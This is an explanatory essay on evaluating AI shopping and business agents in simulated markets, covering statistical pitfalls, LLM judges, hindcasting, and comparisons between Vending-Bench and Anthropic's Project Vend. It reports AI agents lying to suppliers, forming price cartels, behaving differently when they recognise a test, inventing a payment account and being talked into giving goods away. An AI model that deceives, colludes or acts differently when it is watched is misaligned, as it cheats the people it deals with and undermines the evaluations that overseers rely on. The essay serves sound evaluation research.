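Simulated customers that run on the same model often behave too much alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* attributes this to training that rewards common responses, which produces an "average persona". Of the 21 studies it reviewed, 14 compared their results with data about people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found less variety among the simulated agents than among people.

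In a hypothetical example, real customers wait an average of ten days before they dispute a late delivery, with half waiting five days and half waiting 15. The simulated customers all wait ten days, so their average is right. Half of the real customers open a dispute whether deliveries take eight days or 12, but none of the simulated customers do at eight days and all of them do at 12. A card company that relied on the simulation would expect no disputes at eight days and twice the actual number at 12.

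Agents assigned different personalities can still act alike, so evaluators have to measure how much their behavior varies. Similar behavior among sellers' agents may be realistic if real sellers rely on a few models. In that case, evaluators should reproduce the mix of models they expect sellers to use.

### One market is one observation

Agents in the same market affect one another, so a market with 400 agents does not provide 400 independent observations. If one seller's trick spreads to 50 others, the evaluators have not observed 51 independent decisions to cheat. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting observations as independent when they are not. In its example, a million data packets from one network simulation are one experimental unit observed a million times.

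*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested groups of eight copies of one model. The copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a personality questionnaire before and after. In one scenario, their answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits. The shift was 0.76 for copies that had the same information but no discussion, and 1.45 for copies that spent a similar amount of effort thinking alone. The difference between discussing and thinking alone could be due to chance, so most of the shift may come from a long history rather than from contact with other copies.

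The similarity of agents within a group matters more for counting evidence. If ρ is the correlation between agents in the same group of m, their effective number is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The highest correlation in the study was about ρ = 0.13, at which eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. The study found no positive correlation in other cases. If ρ were also 0.13 in a market of 400 agents, they would provide less information than eight independent ones.

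Some outcomes, such as a collapse, happen to the whole world, so each run provides exactly one observation. Suppose evaluators run a simulated town three times and it collapses every time. They might conclude that it nearly always collapses. But if the true collapse rate is p, the chance of three collapses in three independent runs is p³. A 95% confidence interval excludes values of p that would make a result this extreme less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is

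$$p^3 = 0.025, \quad p = 0.025^{1/3} \approx 0.29$$

Three collapses in three runs are therefore compatible with a town that survives 71% of the time.

| Runs, all ending in collapse | Lowest collapse rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 30 | 88% |

If the "several" consistent runs that Akkil and colleagues report for each town were three, the table's second row applies.

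Comparing two sets of rules also takes more than a few runs. With three runs under each set, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Even if every town under the old rules did worse than every town under the new ones, an exact two-sided test would give p = 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs of each, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Chance can easily produce large differences between single runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran three towns with identical rules and no enforcement, and the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33.

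More runs help only if they are independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs on how agents' opinions become alike, but they used only three random seeds, so many shared the same starting population. The paper warns against treating these runs as independent replications. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes reliance on single runs as a critical limitation of earlier work. It reports 30 simulations of an online forum with different seeds and gives confidence intervals for the results.

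### Who decides what counts as harm?

Evaluators can change a result by defining harm differently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues count intimidation as a crime, and it made up almost all the crime in their first study. By Akkil and colleagues' definition, which leaves out intimidation, the same towns would have seemed nearly peaceful. The result can also depend on whether evaluators count attempts or only completed acts. In the original Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals in all five towns.

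Labels for whole societies depend even more on the experimenter's judgment. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as losing more than half of the agents. Three of their five towns meet that definition, but they label only the Grok town a collapse. They call the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, although all ten of its agents had died and the rubric reserves that label for towns with an intact population.

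Language models are often the only affordable judges of thousands of messages, but they make mistakes. In Emergence World, a model read 70,489 logged actions and flagged 81 as deception. The researchers then checked the flags against payments, votes and other records:

| Result of the check | Flags |
|---|---|
| Confirmed deception | 39 |
| False claims made as part of a declared experiment | 11 |
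| Not deception | 14 |
| Impossible to verify | 17 |

Some of the judge's errors penalized honesty. For example, the judge decided an agent had invented a complaint about theft and arson, but the logs showed the complaint was true. The flag count was also higher than the number of separate incidents. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes, because each repetition of a lie counted separately.

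The confirmed cases are a minimum, because checking the flags can't find cases the judge missed. The judge received only the first 300 characters of each entry's details, and when a request to the model failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in that batch as harmless.

False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. Suppose the shopping agent makes 10,000 purchases, 20 of them unauthorized. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 118 flags, of which 100 are mistakes. The evaluators would report a rate of 1.18% instead of the true 0.2%. They can avoid this by comparing every payment in the ledger with the customer's spending limit. For lies and other harms that leave no such record, people should read random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

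### What to report

At a minimum, a report on a simulated market or society should include:

- the full prompts, profiles and tool descriptions, and the results without any instruction that suggests the behavior under study
- how often models can identify the purpose of the experiment from its instructions
- which model plays each role and, for simulated people, how the average and spread of their behavior compare with data on real people
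- which models, wordings, profiles and protocols the evaluators varied, which conclusions survived, and what they left untested
- the number of independent worlds, the result of each one, and any seeds or starting populations they share
- the definition of harm, fixed before the runs, with attempts and completed acts counted separately
- the judge's rates of false alarms and missed cases, and the number of incidents that the logs confirm

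## How can a simulated future be checked against reality?

If evaluators publish their prompts, seeds and definition of harm, others can repeat a simulation of the shopping agent's future market, but the simulation can still be wrong about that market. Evaluators can't yet compare the simulated sellers, prices and overspending rate with the real ones, because those don't exist. They have to rely on indirect checks, at least until part of the new market exists.

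### Checking the parts that already exist

Several parts of the simulated market have real counterparts today. Evaluators can compare the simulated payment system with a real one, and the simulated customers' requests with logged requests. They can also run the shopping agent in the software that customers use. But they have nothing real to compare with the simulated sellers' agents of 2029.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for how far such partial evidence can support a claim about deployment. They grade each kind of evidence the claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim's own grade can't be higher than the lowest of these:

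$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of items whose failure alone would invalidate the claim, and e(d) is the grade of the evidence for item d. Evidence of unclear quality counts as absent. The paper applies this weakest-link rule to 15 aspects of a test environment, such as timing and containment, but the rule works equally well for the parts of a simulated market. The grades below are invented.

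| What the claim depends on | Possible check today | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger records every payment correctly | Compare it with known transactions | Strong |
| The tested agent is the one customers will use | Run the released software | Strong |
| Simulated customers ask for realistic things | Compare their requests with logged ones | Moderate |
| Sellers' agents behave like those of 2029 | None | Absent |

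There is therefore no evidence that the agent rarely overspends in the market of 2029, and a better ledger wouldn't provide any. There can be moderate evidence that it rarely overspends against these simulated sellers, because that claim doesn't need the last row.

Singh and colleagues narrow a claim in the same way for agents that do well in two test environments, WebArena and ToolSandbox. Complete logs and repeatable tasks provide strong evidence of what the agents did there. The evidence for safe use of real accounts is graded "absent" because no evidence shows that permission controls would contain the same agents on those accounts. The tests support only the claim that the agents can complete the tasks with simulated tools.

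The rule gives no probability that an agent is safe. Even strong grades throughout wouldn't prove the claim, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. The rule also gives the same grade to every claim about the sellers of 2029, however carefully evaluators build the simulation. The rule helps evaluators decide what to claim, but they need other checks to tell a good simulation from a bad one.

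### The comparison with cars and spacecraft

Engineers also use simulations to support safety claims about cars, aircraft and spacecraft. Singh and colleagues draw on the principle from this work that a model's credibility depends on its intended use, the evidence for it, its uncertainty and the consequences of a wrong decision. A general label such as "high fidelity" is not enough. A driving simulator might be accurate enough to test lane changes but not braking on ice. Evaluators of agents should state which decision their simulation is meant to inform.

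A simulation does not always need more realism. The paper discusses SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers that researchers use to test attack-detection software. SWaT provides strong evidence of how a detector performs in that plant, but weak evidence that the detector would protect a different one. Making the testbed more realistic would not help with this. Researchers would have to test the detector on another plant and against other attacks.

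An important difference from engineering is that sellers may change their agents once they learn how the shopping agent bargains. Engineers can check a driving simulator on a test track, and the physics of braking will be the same after the car is approved. But other drivers may adapt to automated cars, so the difference is smaller in that case.

Engineers also have standards that help determine what evidence a claim needs, such as ISO/SAE 21434, which adds cybersecurity requirements for road vehicles. Evaluators of tool-using agents mostly have to decide for themselves what belongs in Rel(D), and they could be tempted to leave out whatever they can't support. Singh and colleagues rule out dropping an item merely because its grade is inconvenient. Earlier work on simulation credibility kept the grades separate instead of combining them. Evaluators should also publish the separate grades so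 that readers can see which one limits the claim.

### Hindcasting a change that has already happened

A hindcast is a simulation built only from information available at a past date and scored against what then happened. It tests whether the evaluators' method would have worked before. For example, in early 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Evaluators could try to "predict" how that went:

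1. They choose a cutoff date before the shop opened.
2. They collect only what was available by then, such as the model, the plan for the shop and product prices.
3. They build several versions of the shop, some with customers who simply buy and others with customers who haggle, and decide how likely each version is.
4. They run the simulations and record forecasts, such as an 80% chance that the shop loses money.
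5. They score the forecasts against what happened, and do the same for a simple alternative.

One common score is the squared error of the probability:

$$\text{score} = (p - x)^2$$

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The shop did lose money, so the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A single event says little about a method, so evaluators need hindcasts of many different changes.

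Comparing a simulation with a simple alternative matters because the more sophisticated method may add nothing. One such alternative is to assume that nothing changes, and OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat that assumption.

The main difficulty is that the real outcome can leak into the simulation. In the real shop, an employee's joking request for a tungsten cube set off a craze for metal objects. A 2026 model playing the customers in the hindcast might ask for tungsten cubes because the story was in its training data. Evaluators can use models trained before the cutoff date, but these may be weak or no longer available. They also have to block web searches that return pages published after that date. Replacing names and places helps less, because a model may still recognize an unusual story.

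Evaluators can test for leaks by asking the model directly what happened. They can also compare how accurately it hindcasts events from before and after its training data ends. If it does well only on the earlier events, it is probably remembering them.

The people who design the hindcast may also know the outcome, and may add haggling customers only because they have heard about the discounts. It is better to choose outcomes that nobody on the team has looked at, as OpenAI did with the revised forecasts for GPT-5.4.

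A model can also remember the design of a test. The Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) describes a case from Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from a paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It finished 12th with $9,628, partly because of its caution.

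OpenAI's retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were a kind of hindcast, but they concerned new models in an existing chat product. The published work on Magentic Marketplace, BazaarBench and Emergence World includes no hindcast of a new condition, so the method has apparently not been tried on these simulations. Even repeated successful hindcasts would cover only changes that actually happened, and those may have been easier to foresee than the ones evaluators now worry about.

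### A simulated shop and a real one

Anthropic's office shop came after a simulation of a similar business, so the two can be roughly compared. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agents searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them, and GPT-4o wrote the replies using real information about each company. A formula calculated sales from price, weather, day of the week and product variety. A second agent did the physical work, such as restocking.

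Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end of five runs. A person who tried the task once ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Failures usually began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived on its delivery date before the goods came later that day. The agent then failed to restock the machine and lost track of the task. One Sonnet run ended with the agent trying to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

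In the real shop, known as Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claude ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

| Failure | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on imagined events | Yes, such as the supposed cybercrime | Yes, such as a restocking conversation with a person who did not exist |
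| Treating goods as delivered too early | Yes, often | Not reported |
| Giving discounts and free goods to persuasive customers | Impossible, because customers couldn't talk | Yes, often |
| Sending customers' payments to an invented account | Impossible, because the software handled payments | Yes, for a time |

The simulation was useful for showing that agents could lose touch with reality over long periods. It didn't reveal the problem of persuasive customers, because it modeled customers with a formula that couldn't ask for discounts. The delivery failure may be partly due to the simulation's clock, since agents started work in the morning and goods could arrive later in the day.

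The comparison has several weaknesses. The two models were different, and the real shop was partly simulated too. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, secretly played the wholesaler, and the agent's emails never reached outside businesses. The customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. To find out why the results differed, evaluators could run Sonnet 3.7 in Vending-Bench with the shop's instructions and tools, then add customers who haggle.

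### What the later phases added

In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and that the business expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

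Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so an evaluator who counted only discounts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them.

The agents still made mistakes that a vending simulation would probably not include. They nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running their own machine into giving away its entire stock.

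Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines to improve its simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. This is a sensible use of a pilot, but the same pilot can no longer be an independent test of the improved simulation. The published list of changes also doesn't include customers who haggle over prices, one of the main problems in the real shop.

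Small changes to the simulated business may affect an agent's results as much as a better model does. *AutoVend* (2026) gives an agent 20 machines that share a warehouse, and each restock takes time and requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of rules for managing stock. An evaluator who had seen only Sonnet's average in the original Vending-Bench might have expected agents to do well.

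Newer pilots give agents more freedom. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an agent running a San Francisco shop dismissed an employee. Vending-Bench has no employees, so it couldn't have predicted when an agent would fire someone. Each shop is also only one observation. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favorable account of an agent's café in Stockholm, whereas the San Francisco shop was losing money in September.

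In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents started 15 real online businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. The published results for Fable 5.2 show 11 sales and an average loss of about $203.

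These losses are consistent with the large profits in Vending-Bench 2. The agents that lost money had to invent a business and find customers within 77 hours, whereas agents in the simulation get a working vending machine and a year to run it. A pilot can confirm or refute a simulation only if both have the same task, period and measure of success.

### Checking predictions as the market arrives

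The future market will probably arrive gradually, so evaluators can test some of their predictions early. They should register each prediction with a definition, a range and the event that triggers the check. For the shopping agent, the trigger might be its first 500 purchases from sellers' agents.

Suppose the simulation predicts that the agent will agree to a price above its limit, then correct itself, in 4% of such purchases. On today's websites, this happens in 1%. In 500 purchases, the evaluators would expect about 20 cases if the simulation is right and five if nothing has changed, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. This sample would be too small to check the predicted rate of unauthorized payments. Even if the prediction of 50 incidents per 100,000 tasks is exactly right, there is a 78% chance of seeing none in 500.

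| Stage | What evaluators can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish a protocol | Whether the simulated messages and refund rules match it | How sellers will use it |
| A few sellers use agents | Whether common warning signs appear as often as predicted | Rare incidents and large-scale manipulation |
| Sellers' agents handle a tenth of the agent's tasks | The rate of unauthorized payments | Behavior when nearly all sellers use agents |
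| Sellers' agents handle most tasks | The prediction for the full market | Later changes to the market |

An early match between the simulation and reality is weaker evidence than an early mismatch, because the first sellers to use agents may be large retailers with reputations to protect. Dishonest sellers may arrive only once there are enough shopping agents to be worth exploiting. If the simulation mispredicts even the honest sellers, evaluators should fix it before using it to predict the dishonest ones.

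If sellers never adopt agents, the prediction about overspending is untested rather than wrong. A forecast that most sellers would use agents by 2029 would be wrong in that case, so evaluators should register and score that forecast separately.

### Giving a bound or a direction instead of a rate

Evaluators sometimes have too little evidence to support a specific rate but enough to support a weaker claim. Suppose they believe that their simulated sellers cover at least 90% of the situations the agent will meet, and the agent shows the warning sign in 4% of those. They know nothing about the other situations, where the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If s is the share covered and r is the simulated rate, the overall rate lies between

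$$s \times r \quad \text{and} \quad s \times r + (1-s)$$

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.04, this gives a range from 3.6% to 13.6%. The range is wide because it accounts for the unknown 10%. For unauthorized payments, the same method gives an upper limit of just over 10%, about 200 times the simulated rate of 50 per 100,000, so it doesn't help a company decide how much money to set aside for refunds.

Limiting the possible damage is often more useful. If the payment system refuses to charge more than $900 in total for a laptop, the purchase can't cost the customer more than that, whatever the sellers' agents say. Singh and colleagues point out that such a control makes the claim depend less on the agent and more on the control. The control therefore needs its own evidence, and evaluators would have to check that the agent can't raise the limit, split the purchase into several payments or pay in some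 other way.

A simulation may also reliably predict whether a rate will rise or fall, even when it can't reliably predict the rate itself. If overspending rises in every plausible version of the market when sellers use agents, evaluators can report the increase without estimating its size. This would be enough to justify a spending limit, but not to decide whether the limit's benefits outweigh the purchases it would block.

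### The agents will change too

Even a perfect simulation of the 2029 market would test the wrong agent if evaluators ran a 2026 model in it, because most customers will probably be using a newer model by then. In the notation used earlier, evaluators can measure R(2026 agent, future market), but they want to know R(2029 agent, future market).

One option is to test several generations of the agent in both the present and the future market. These invented figures are incidents per 100,000 tasks:

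| Agent | Today's market | Simulated future market | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 80 | 10 |
| 2025 | 4 | 60 | 15 |
| 2026 | 2 | 50 | 25 |

If the next agent causes one incident in today's market and the ratio stays at 25, it would cause 25 in the future market. But the ratio has been rising, because the agents have improved faster in the market they were built for. If the ratio rises to 40, the next agent would cause 40 incidents. Someone who looked only at today's market would expect incidents in the future market to halve, but they might fall by only a fifth.

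Three generations are too few to choose between these forecasts, and longer trends can also mislead. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a straight line rising by $822 a month closely fits the models that set records (R² = 0.95), but it leaves out all the others. Claude Opus 5 made an average of $11,182, and its successor, Opus 5.5, made $9,235. Scores vary enough between runs that this drop could be chance, but customers who switched to the newer model should not have counted on an improvement.

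Conduct can change even more abruptly than profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes GPT-6 Sol as the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra had never done so. In a version of the test where agents run competing machines, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, although it still lied to suppliers. The two Opus models faced different competitors, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a trend based on earlier models would have given little warning of either change.

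A trend can also break because newer models recognize the test. A benchmark described by peralice puts models in situations that tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model, but the improvement was mainly in situations that were recognizable as traps.

Before relying on a trend, evaluators can test it by using only the results of older generations of agents to predict those of the newest, then measuring the error. If the error is already large for a model released six months later, a forecast for 2029 has little value. Evaluators should also keep old agents and environments so they can rerun every generation under the same conditions.

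The sellers' agents will improve too, so evaluators should vary both sides, for example by testing each generation of the shopping agent against each generation of sellers' agents. In Project Deal, a stronger model's advantage depended on the other side having a weaker one, and overspending might also depend on the gap between buyer and seller. If overspending stays near 5% when both sides come from the same generation, newer agents on both sides may not change it much. If it rises with each generation, the sellers' agents are getting better at persuasion faster than the shopping agent is getting better at resisting it, and a test with today's agents would make the future market look too safe.
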